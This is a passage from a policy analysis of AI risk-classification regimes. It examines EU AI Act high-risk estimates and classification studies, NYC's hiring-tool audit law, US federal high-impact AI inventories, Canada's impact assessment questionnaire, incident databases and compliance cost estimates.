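The hydrocodone studies show why regulators should track close substitutes as well as the product they restrict. Once CV-ranking tools are classed as high-risk, a recruiter might instead paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best ten. Sales of ranking tools would fall, which might look like success, but applicants would face the same hazard without the required testing. If recruiters went back to reading CVs themselves, the result would depend on how biased they are compared with the tools. Regulators would see none of this by counting compliant products, so researchers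 would need to survey recruiters before and after the duties begin.

Regulators could also repeat the problem that Fiedler found in the device data. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents once the high-risk duties apply, so reports will rise then even if the tools become safer. To compare the tools before and after the change, regulators would need figures from before December 2027, such as bias test results for a fixed sample of tools.

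Tools already on the market by that date could serve as a comparison group, since most won't have the new duties until their design changes significantly. But providers decide when to redesign, and those who expect to pass easily may redesign first. That would make the duties look cheaper and more effective than they are, just as the petitioned device moves would have exaggerated the gains from a lower class. A better comparison would come from places that adopt the same rule at different times for reasons unrelated to the products. Twelve American states restricted tramadol before the federal government did in 2014, and Gupta and colleagues used the staggered dates to confirm that prescriptions fell under state rules too. American states that adopt similar AI rules in different years could allow the same kind of test.

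## Trials of the EU classification rules on real AI systems

The burden of the high-risk tier depends on how many products fall into it. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated, without counting any, that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Lawmakers had yet to settle the list of high-risk uses, so the Commission assumed that the list would cover only exceptional cases. It calculated that meeting the requirements for every AI application in the EU would cost about €3 billion in 2025, so meeting them for 5 to 15% would cost between €100 million and €500 million. At 25%, the same method gives about €750 million.

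In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned the estimate, which he quoted as 10%. He called the draft's definition of high-risk systems expansive and asked for a new assessment by Parliament's own staff. Several groups have since tested the rules by applying them to lists of real systems.

### Counts based on the drafts

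In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) worked with experts in computer science and law to classify German AI products and projects listed on the national platform Lernende Systeme. They used the Commission's original draft of April 2021 and concluded that it would regulate about 30% of these systems. This figure includes every system above the lowest tier, so it can't be compared directly with the Commission's estimate of the high-risk share. The researchers warn that the platform's list is not representative, and they often couldn't tell whether certain provisions applied.

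appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, measured how common such doubts were. appliedAI (2023), in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, classified 106 systems from a public library of AI uses in ordinary business functions. It worked from the Commission's draft, amendments proposed in Parliament in April 2022, and the Council's position of November 2022.

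| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| All ten functions | 19 (18%) | 42 (40%) | 44 (42%) | 106, including one possibly banned |

The high-risk share is therefore between 18% and 58%, depending on where the unclear cases belong. appliedAI expected cautious companies to treat a doubtful system as high-risk, while people in the EU institutions told it that most of the unclear cases could belong in the lower tier. Vague wording causes false alarms if companies are cautious, but missed hazards if they follow the incentive that Gasiola and colleagues describe and argue for the lower tier. appliedAI also heard from vendors that customers were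 reluctant to use any AI that might turn out to be high-risk. This evidence is only anecdotal, but if such reluctance is common, an unclear tier can discourage customers from using a harmless product years before any duty applies.

Most of the doubts concerned undefined terms. For example, AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure is high-risk, but the people classifying systems couldn't tell whether the European or the national definition of "critical infrastructure" applied. The draft covered systems that allocate tasks to workers, but didn't make clear whether this included systems that only recommend who should do what. Banks must by law look for money laundering, and it was unclear whether software for this purpose works "on behalf of" the police. It was also unclear whether software that predicts when a machine will fail counted as a safety component, since it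 may prevent accidents without being part of the machine.

appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which publishes the results, reports that missing details about some systems contributed to the unclear classifications. It also reports that the systems come mainly from industry and disproportionately from Germany. The analysis predates the final Act, so it leaves out the exemption filter, which could move some of the 19 high-risk systems to a lower tier.

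### A vote among five language models

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, is the largest test so far and the first large one to use the final Act. It covers 628 German start-ups and was finished before the Commission issued draft guidelines in May 2026 to reduce the number of unclear cases. The Bavarian digital ministry funded the study as part of a programme that helps small firms comply with the Act.

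A language model with web search first read each start-up's website and described its uses of AI, 2,451 in all. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, then classified each use separately, following a prompt in which lawyers and AI experts had turned the Act into instructions. The most common answer became the provisional label, with ties going to the lower tier. Two human reviewers independently checked each label, and if either objected, they discussed the case and chose the most reasonable tier. Each start-up then received the tier of its riskiest use.

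The reviewers couldn't classify 69 of the 628 start-ups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were unregulated. None had a banned use, unsurprisingly, since a company is unlikely to advertise a banned practice on its website. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 23% if none of the unclear start-ups were high-risk and 34% if all of them were.

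The institute compared the models' votes with the reviewers' final decisions.

| Final tier after review | Models voted high-risk | Models voted transparency | Models voted unregulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Unregulated | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The models' classifications matched the reviewers' for 501 start-ups, or 89.6%. The models classified 197 start-ups as high-risk, and the reviewers kept that label for 142. The other 55 were false alarms, or 13% of the 417 start-ups that the reviewers placed outside the high-risk tier. Judged against the reviewers' labels, the models missed no high-risk start-ups. Without the human check, the study would have reported a high-risk share of 35% instead of 25%.

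#### Why the count of missed cases is doubtful

The reviewers saw the models' label for each start-up before choosing a tier themselves. People who see a plausible answer first tend to accept it, especially when it comes with written reasons, as these labels did. The reviewers moved 57 start-ups to a lower tier and only one to a higher tier. The models may have tended to assign tiers that were too high, as the institute believes. But the same pattern would appear if the reviewers examined every high-risk label closely and passed over labels like "document search, unregulated" more quickly.

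The procedure could also miss high-risk uses in two ways. When two models voted high-risk, two voted unregulated and one chose something else, the tie rule chose unregulated. And if the web search overlooked a use, neither the models nor the reviewers considered it. If the reviewers wrongly accepted 5% of the 362 labels below high-risk, 18 more start-ups would be high-risk, raising the share to about 29%. The institute could check for such errors cheaply by asking lawyers who haven't seen the labels to classify a random sample.

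The false alarms are more credible because the reviewers had to reject the models' answer to find them, and because a sponsor that wanted to show a heavy regulatory burden would have had no reason to remove 55 start-ups from the high-risk tier.

#### Why 25% doesn't refute the Commission

The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15% does not apply to German AI start-ups. But the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted companies by their riskiest application. The start-ups had about four applications each, 2,451 in total. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk application, these would make up about 6% of the total, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If each had four and all were high-risk, the share would be about 23%. The published count by company is compatible with both.

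The count by company is still useful for estimating how many young firms will have high-risk duties, because a start-up with one high-risk product and three unregulated ones has to meet the high-risk requirements for that product. It is a weaker guide to how many products will be high-risk, and it doesn't represent AI as a whole. The start-ups applied to join the institute's list or were nominated by its partners, mainly investors and technology companies. Each had to have AI at its core or use it significantly, and had to be less than ten years old or have moved its core business to AI within that time. A long-established chain of bakeries that uses AI to forecast sales would therefore not be on the list.

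The 25% may also be too high because the reviewers ignored the exemption filter, which they had no official guidance on how to apply. If a quarter of the 142 start-ups could use it, the share would fall to 19%. The institute also gives autonomous driving as an example of a high-risk use in transport. The EU regulates cars mainly through its vehicle safety laws, so some of these start-ups may have few duties under the AI Act itself.

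These sources of error pull in different directions, and the four estimates measure different things.

| Source | Legal text | What it counted | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | Its own proposal | All AI applications (an assumption) | 5–15% | Not considered |
| Hauer and colleagues | Draft of April 2021 | Systems on a German platform | Part of the 30% regulated | Often, for some provisions |
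| appliedAI | Drafts of 2021–22 | 106 business systems | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | Final Act, without the filter | Start-ups by riskiest use | 25% of those classified | 11% |

The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% may not mean that the final Act is much clearer than the drafts. The two studies used different samples, and in the later one five models proposed an answer for the reviewers to accept or reject. People who classify a system without a proposed answer are more likely to end up unsure.

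### People classifying their own systems

Under the Act, providers classify their own products, often without a lawyer. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), who all work at Siemens, turned the final Act into an online questionnaire with definitions, examples and contact details for an expert. In *Self-Service or Not?*, they tested it with 78 employees of an international company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 of them use it on their own projects, ranging from software that estimates the voltage in local power grids to video analysis that detects fights on trains. The other 67 then used an improved version alone.

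Of these 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question that asks whether the system falls under another EU product law and needs an outside check before sale, which is the Annex I route into the high-risk tier. To answer it, a person has to know the scope and procedures of about 20 laws, and most engineers know only the laws that cover their own products. Familiar definitions can also mislead them, because the EU's machinery rules define "safety component" differently from the AI Act.

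In the observed sessions, people also found it hard to classify systems with many functions or unfinished features, because they couldn't say what the system was for. Several misread the questions about banned practices as being about how someone might misuse the system, rather than what the provider intended it for, and so classified harmless products as banned.

The figure of 21 in 67 counts the people who noticed a difficulty. Some of them may still have reached the right tier, and an engineer who felt confident applying the machinery definition may have reached the wrong one. The researchers saw misclassifications in the observed sessions but didn't report how many, and they give no accuracy figure for the 67. Only half of the observed users who rated their confidence felt able to classify a system with the tool alone. The participants had also volunteered to take part and worked at a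 company with plenty of technical expertise. Many small firms would probably find the questions harder.

#### A test with an answer key

Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, measured how accurately people classified AI systems under the 2021 draft. Seven people with legal backgrounds and nine without sorted eight systems into the four tiers. Each classified four systems using the text of the draft and the other four using a decision tree of 20 yes-or-no questions leading to a tier. Four of the eight systems were "obvious" ones that the draft itself discusses, such as a spam filter, and the researchers scored accuracy only on these.

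| Correct answers on obvious cases | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 78.6% (11 of 14) |
| No legal background | 61.1% (11 of 18) | 66.7% (12 of 18) |
| Everyone | 65.6% (21 of 32) | 71.9% (23 of 32) |

People got about a third of the easy cases wrong when they had only the text. Non-lawyers with the tree came close to lawyers without it. But each group got only one more answer right with the tree, which could easily be chance.

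The answer key is also open to question. The researchers count one of the "obvious" cases, a system that recognises patients' emotions, as high-risk, but nearly half the people who classified it with the tree chose the tier with only transparency duties. They may have been right under the draft, because emotion recognition became a general entry in Annex III only in the final Act.

The researchers also measured how much people agreed with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Values below 0.67 are usually too low to support even tentative conclusions. On the obvious cases, alpha rose from 0.32 without the decision tree to 0.44 with it. On the four difficult cases, it fell from 0.23 to 0.09, so agreement among people using the tree was barely above chance.

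One of the difficult systems monitors a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to make the driver go on for longer. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and should be banned. Others called it high-risk because they saw it as a workplace tool that benefits drivers and employers. The decision tree probably contributed to the split, because its first question is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values, and people answer that according to their own values. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as banned. Annex III avoids this question in most cases by naming the use, which is the advantage of precise rules that Kaplow describes.

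#### Agreement on hiring, disagreement on body scans

A November 2026 test shows the same contrast under the Act as amended that year. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) evaluated a program that reads a system's documentation, finds the facts that determine its tier, and drafts the requirements the system would have to meet. Five AI ethics experts, none of them lawyers, then judged for themselves which tier applied to each of two real open-source systems.

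All five experts, like the program, classified a tool for ranking job applicants' CVs as high-risk. The other system outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. The program classified it as high-risk because the system appeared to sort people by biometric traits. Three experts agreed, one thought the system was banned, and one couldn't tell. Two, including one who had agreed, commented that the documentation didn't contain enough information to support applying the biometric rule.

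The researchers had chosen the scanning system because its tier was open to dispute, so the split is weak evidence of how often experts disagree. The experts also saw the program's answer before giving their own, which may have increased agreement on both systems. The program looks for 44 facts about each system, and the documentation left 38 of them unknown for the hiring tool and 39 for the scanning system. Knowing that the hiring tool ranks applicants was enough to settle its tier, but the scanning system's tier depended on a detail that the documentation left unclear.

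#### Language models without human review

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model that looks up the relevant articles of the Act before it answers. The model classified 339 descriptions of invented AI systems, each of which another model had written to fit a given risk tier.

| Intended tier | Share of the tier's systems it found | Share of its labels that were right |
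|---|---|---|
| Banned | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 88% | 82% |
| Transparency only | 88% | 51% |
| Unregulated | 29% | 97% |

The model put most of the unregulated systems in a higher tier, usually transparency. Some of these errors are due to the benchmark, which defines the transparency tier partly by the Act's rules on data quality. Those rules apply only to high-risk systems, so the border between the two lowest tiers was wrong. No lawyer checked all the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that some "high-risk" examples could be banned, such as a system that manipulates social media to influence voters.

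The model also missed about one high-risk system in eight, even though the writer of each example had been told to make it high-risk. Five larger models voting together should do better, but this result makes the institute's count of zero missed cases harder to believe. Newer models will probably apply the Act more accurately than those in either study, but they still won't have information that a website leaves out.

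### Vague words, missing facts and the list itself

A classification can go wrong because the Act's wording is unclear, the classifier lacks a fact about the product, or the list puts the use in the wrong tier. Nobody has designed a study to separate these causes, but the start-up data allow a rough division between cases of unclear wording and cases of missing facts.

Of the 628 start-ups, 58 had a label that the reviewers overruled, and 69 remained unclear. Together they make up a fifth of the sample. The models and reviewers read the same descriptions, so most of the 58 disagreements were probably about the meaning of the rules or how to apply them. The institute's examples of unclear cases mostly concern missing facts:

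- A program that monitors batteries could be high-risk if it performs a safety function.
- A news-monitoring agent has transparency duties if it writes text, but not if it only finds articles.
- A motion-tracking system for sports teams and clinics might also be able to identify people.

On this evidence, misread or vague rules and missing facts each account for about half of the visible problems. The split is approximate because the institute attributes some unclear cases to unsettled law, which would raise the share due to wording, while some of the overruled labels may be mistakes by the models. Wording was the larger problem in appliedAI's earlier study of the drafts, which traced the main doubts in all four problem areas to undefined terms.

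Definitions and worked examples help with vague words, and examples were among the aids that people in the questionnaire study opened most often. But they can't supply missing facts about a system. For example, predictive maintenance software may be unregulated in a factory but high-risk in a wind farm, and a shift planner may be unregulated if it uses expected customer numbers but high-risk if it uses workers' personal traits. A provider usually knows which version it sells, so it could easily classify many systems that outside researchers couldn't. General products are harder because buyers decide how to use them. Their providers have to restrict the permitted uses in the documentation or prepare for the highest tier that a buyer's use might trigger.

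None of these studies can detect errors in the list itself, because they all score reviewers against the Act. A reviewer who puts a tenant-ranking program in the unregulated tier is marked correct, although the program may harm tenants as much as a hiring tool harms applicants. A reviewer who puts a harmless job-matching tool in the high-risk tier is also marked correct. Both tools get the wrong level of protection. If one in five of the 142 high-risk start-ups and one in 20 of the 417 others belonged in a different tier by their real hazard, that would add 28 false alarms and 21 missed hazards, nearly as many errors as the 58 labels that the reviewers overruled.

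To find the true rates, researchers would have to test both products that the Act covers and products that it doesn't for harm. They could, for example, submit matched pairs of fictitious applicants, identical except for ethnicity, to hiring tools that are covered and tenant-ranking programs that aren't, and compare how often the scores within a pair differ.

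## Evidence from AI in use: opt-outs, incidents and compliance costs

In the classification exercises, people judged which tier a system would belong in. US federal agencies and New York City employers have had to make a similar judgment about their own tools, and their actual duties depend on it.

### New York employers judging their own tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring and promotion tools every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

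Suppose one employer gives a program's score 30% of the weight in its decision and divides the rest equally among four other criteria. The law covers this tool because the score outweighs each of the other criteria, which count for 17.5% apiece. If a second employer gives the same program's score 40% and an interview 45%, the law doesn't cover the tool, although the score counts for more of the decision. Each employer sets its own weights, and no official has to approve its conclusion about whether the law applies.

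For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

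The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have no visible audit because it doesn't use such a tool, has concluded that the law doesn't cover it, has never heard of the law, or has put the report where nobody can find it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call null compliance. If a tenth of the 267 employers used covered tools, 14 audits would mean that about half of those users complied. If six-tenths used them, fewer than one in ten complied. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

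The published audits are also a poor guide to how biased the tools are. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group, and American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.7. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

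Employers have a reason to hide bad results. The law doesn't forbid a biased tool, but a posted ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that doesn't post its results could be fined at most $547,500 a year, which may be much less than a lawsuit would cost. Their sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. A wider search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public audit reports by early November 2024, still few for a city of that size.

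The city could have investigated further, but it did little. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's complaint line to report hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency.

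Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency took the 32 companies it reviewed from published lists of employers that had posted an audit. The review therefore left out employers that had posted nothing, which are the ones most likely to have wrongly exempted themselves. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, so the agency is unlikely to see such evidence by waiting for complaints.

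### US federal agencies and the "principal basis" test

The US government keeps a better record of its own opt-outs. An April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, defines an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo also lists categories it presumes are high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and a way for people to appeal.

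OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to list every AI use, including those in development or retired, with exceptions for defence, intelligence and most research. Agencies could report 20 kinds of ordinary office AI, such as scheduling meetings or drafting documents, as a group. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 individual uses in the resulting inventory, of which agencies declared 445, or 12.3%, to be high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies determined another 110 uses were not high-impact, although the rules presume that they are.

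If all 445 declared uses were in the presumed categories, agencies exempted 110 of the 555 uses in those categories, or about one in five. The share is higher if some declared uses fell outside those categories. New York can't make even this rough estimate, because employers there don't have to report that they opted out.

The high-impact share was 16.5% in 2024, under a Biden administration rule that covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Part of the fall in 2025 comes from NASA, which reported 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. Brookings also matched records of more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those in the stricter tier in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 moved down, while eight others moved into it. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that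 the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, calls that test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. One of the downgraded uses sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. If agents read every threat in the order the program sets, the program makes no decisions, but an agent may reach a threat at the bottom of the list too late. Friedler's test would cover this program, but it would also cover one that only fetches an applicant's file, so it would cause more false alarms.

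Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for their high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what several agencies did as the deadline approached. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) covers that department's late update in July. Agencies could exempt a use from the requirements in four ways.

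| Way out | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the use is not high-impact | Output is not a principal basis for a decision | Search tool with facial recognition for screening visa applicants |
| Call it a pilot | Limited scale and duration, certified by the chief AI officer | Immigration agency's licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025 |
| Grant a waiver | A requirement would raise overall risk or block critical work | Document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory |
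| Retire it | Use stops | Score estimating whether a migrant will abscond |

Agencies hardly used waivers. The Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in force, and that waiver covered a tool that wasn't high-impact. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a yearly renewal, whereas relabelling a tool can require much less. When Customs and Border Protection moved a mobile identity check for travellers out of the high-impact tier, it gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had already published. The immigration agency also deleted the safeguard entries for its licence plate reader when it relabelled the tool a pilot.

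Some relabelling was probably right. The Energy Department had classed two Copilot products, Microsoft's general office assistants, as high-impact and then moved them down. Unless staff were using them for decisions about people, the first label was too high. The downgrades alone don't show under-protection, but when an agency gives no reason for a downgrade, no one can check whether it was justified.

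The duties may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. But an agency may have tested a tool without filling in the form. Some agencies have since added details, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which completed the entries for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses.

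### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment, even if the system only helps an official and is not the main basis for the decision. Before using the system, the department must fill in a questionnaire and publish the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, on matters such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, and the duties increase with the level. For example, under peer review guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), systems at levels 2 to 4 need a review, with at least one expert at levels 2 and 3.

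With four levels, duties increase in smaller steps than the EU's single step into the high-risk tier. Even a system at the lowest level leaves a public record, while the New York law provides none for tools that employers exempt. But the department still answers the questions itself. If the line between two levels were at 50 points and a system scored 52, the department could avoid the heavier duties by reconsidering one doubtful answer, an easy form of "risk hacking".

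Officials can correct questions that work poorly. Kate Kaye, in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), reports that the designers have repeatedly re-evaluated the questionnaire and updated its criteria since the directive took effect in April 2019. Frequent updates suit a fast-changing technology, though they make it harder to compare scores from different years. To find out whether the score measures hazard, the government would have to check whether systems at higher levels cause more harm, for example by comparing how often people successfully appeal their decisions.

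### What incident records can show

Opt-out records concern uses that the rules nearly cover. News reports are the main source of evidence on harm from uses that no rule mentions. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, assembled 264,776 news reports of specific AI failures and harms, grouped them into 54,386 incidents, and assigned each incident to one of the AI Act's four tiers.

Labelling incidents by risk tier could show how much recorded harm comes from outside the high-risk list, but the labels are too unreliable. Experts reviewed the labels on 2,285 incidents, and a language model then labelled the whole collection. On a test sample, its labels matched the experts' only 54% of the time. Errors on this scale can badly distort a total. For example, if 20% of incidents involved high-risk uses, and a model correctly labelled 60% of these but also labelled 25% of the others high-risk,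 the measured high-risk share would be 32%.

A news story about an incident may not contain enough information to determine the AI system's risk tier. If an employer pastes CVs into a general chatbot and rejects the candidates it ranks lowest, the harm belongs under employment, but the chatbot's provider sold it for general use. Labellers may also call any serious incident "high-risk", whatever its legal category.

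The labels for the type of harm are more informative. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 18% of the total, fraud and targeted manipulation for 12%, and false or misleading information for 11%. An incident can have more than one label, so these shares can't be added. Annex III has no entry for voice-cloning scams, and its entry on elections would cover only some false information. A substantial part of recorded harm therefore seems to come from uses outside Annex III.

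That doesn't mean the list should cover them. Criminals who clone voices would ignore a requirement to write a risk management file. Duties on the company that sells the cloning software might help, if it can detect or block abuse. The case for listing companion chatbots is stronger, because their providers are known companies that could test whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves. The Act requires little more of these providers than disclosing that the chatbot is a machine. Apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent were also outside the high-risk list, until the 2026 amendment banned them.

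#### Reporting bias

Incident records contain what journalists notice, publish and describe clearly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) calls this reporting bias a key limitation of studies based on incident databases, but still considers the records reasonable material for testing theories of risk. In *RiskNet*, about two thirds of the event reports come from one commercial collection of negative Chinese-language news about AI, so a different collection would have produced a different mix of harms. Coverage is also uneven, with about 30% of the incidents appearing in only one report each and the most-covered incident appearing in 151.

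Some kinds of harm are much more likely than others to be reported in the news. Fake videos of politicians are made to be seen, and deaths draw attention through families and inquests, but hiring discrimination usually stays hidden. If regulators moved uses between tiers based on the number of news reports, they would tend to tighten the rules for visible harms and neglect discrimination.

#### The missing denominator

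Even with a complete list of harms, regulators would need to know how many people used each system to calculate the probability of harm. Suppose journalists report 40 incidents involving a companion chatbot with 20 million users, and four involving a hiring tool that ranked 200,000 applicants. If one in ten of the chatbot's harms becomes public, but only one in 1,000 of the hiring tool's, then the chatbot harmed 400 people, or one user in 50,000, and the hiring tool harmed 4,000, or one applicant in 50. The risk to each person is 1,000 times as high with the hiring tool, even though the chatbot has ten times as many reported incidents.

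Aviation regulators can use accident reports to set priorities partly because they know how many flights take off and because crashes are hard to hide. AI regulators usually don't know how often AI systems are used or what share of harms is discovered.

Incident records can also reveal hazards that the risk tiers missed, but they can't show that a tool was placed in the high-risk tier unnecessarily. A tool in that tier may have no incidents because it was always harmless or because the duties made it safe.

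### What compliance costs

Estimates of what the high-risk tier costs still usually start from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered. It puts the first-year cost for one high-risk product in a firm of 50 people at €216,000 to €319,000. In the decision-theory example, controls costing €1 million were worthwhile for the ranking tool if the probability of harm was above 1.7%. If the controls cost €319,000 instead, that cut-off falls to about 0.5%, so where the tier should begin depends largely on the cost estimate.

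The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, argued that a small business could pay up to €400,000 if its product required a new quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls how it designs and tests products. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that led the study, replied that this misquoted its work. It had estimated that setting up an entirely new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus a further amount. It also objected that the critics had treated whole sectors of the economy as high-risk. In education, for example, the draft's high-risk category covered only systems that assess students or determine access.

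The quality system costs about as much as the whole first-year estimate, so a company's total cost depends heavily on whether it already has one. Commission staff left it out of their calculation, saying that most companies that make AI systems already have one and that counting it would be "misleading". ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes this answer and one from Ben Mueller, the critics' main author, who said the debate really depended on what fraction of AI systems would be high-risk.

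Each side was probably right about different companies. A medical device manufacturer already needs such a system under other laws, so AI in its products adds less cost. A start-up with 15 employees and one hiring tool, the kind of firm legislators worry about most, probably has no such system. An average cost across both kinds of company would therefore be too high for the manufacturer and too low for the start-up.

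Later estimates of compliance costs add limited evidence. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, warned that high costs could cripple small firms, but it based its calculation on the 2021 study, so the two estimates aren't independent. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, reports interviews with firms from eight countries and cautions that its numbers don't represent the industry.

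BSI (2025), a certification company that carries out assessments under the Act, now lists prices of €2,720 for five hours of support and €9,630 for 20 hours. Reissuing a certificate, for example after a change in its scope, costs at least €1,088. Most companies with a listed use, including those that make hiring tools, will assess themselves and won't pay these fees. Their main cost will be their own staff's time, which price lists don't include.

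The best measurement of compliance costs would come from companies' accounts after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. It should separate work the Act caused from work the company would have done anyway. For example, a provider that already tests for bias because its customers demand it should count only the extra documentation. Respondents to company surveys tend not to make this distinction, and those who oppose the law have a reason to report the larger figure.

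### Benefits lost without an invoice

Compliance budgets leave out the value of useful products that companies withdraw or never build. If a law drives away nearly everyone who would have had to comply, its total compliance cost could be very low.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using hiring tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Nobody has compared the tools' decisions with those of the recruiters who replaced them, so it is unclear whether the change was an improvement. Applicants and employers lost something if the tools were fairer or faster than the recruiters, but if the tools were biased, the law worked, though not in the way its drafters intended.

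Federal inventories raise the same problem. By July 2026, Homeland Security had retired both a score that predicted whether migrants would abscond and a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. A bad prediction from the first might have kept people in detention, while the second might have saved lives. FedScoop reported no reason for either decision, so the tools may have failed, cost too much or been too much trouble to document. If the inventory stated why each tool was retired and what replaced it, readers could tell whether retiring it had avoided a harm or lost a benefit.

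### Data for comparing the two errors

To compare over-protection with under-protection, a regulator needs to express both as a yearly loss in the same unit. Suppose a country has 1,000 hiring-related tools, 300 in the high-risk tier and 700 outside it, either because their providers opted out or because no entry covers them. The regulator draws 100 tools at random from each group and gives them the same bias test. It finds that 40 of the tested high-risk tools are so harmless that the duties achieve nothing, and that five of the tested tools outside the tier are harmful.

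If compliance costs €300,000 a year per tool, the 120 false alarms implied across the tier waste €36 million. If controls would have averted €3 million in harm for each harmful tool outside the tier, each missed hazard costs €2.7 million net of compliance, and 35 of them cost €94.5 million. On these figures, under-protection does more than twice as much damage. But if the duties also drove ten harmless tools off the market, each worth €6 million a year to its users, false alarms would cost €96 million, slightly more than the missed hazards. The comparison therefore depends on the value lost when harmless tools are withdrawn, which is the hardest of these losses to observe.

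The calculation needs several records that regulators mostly don't have:

- a register of tools whose providers opted out, with reasons, and a separate market survey to find tools that nobody registered;
- the number of people each tool affects;
- test results from random samples both inside and outside the tier, rather than from tools that attracted complaints;
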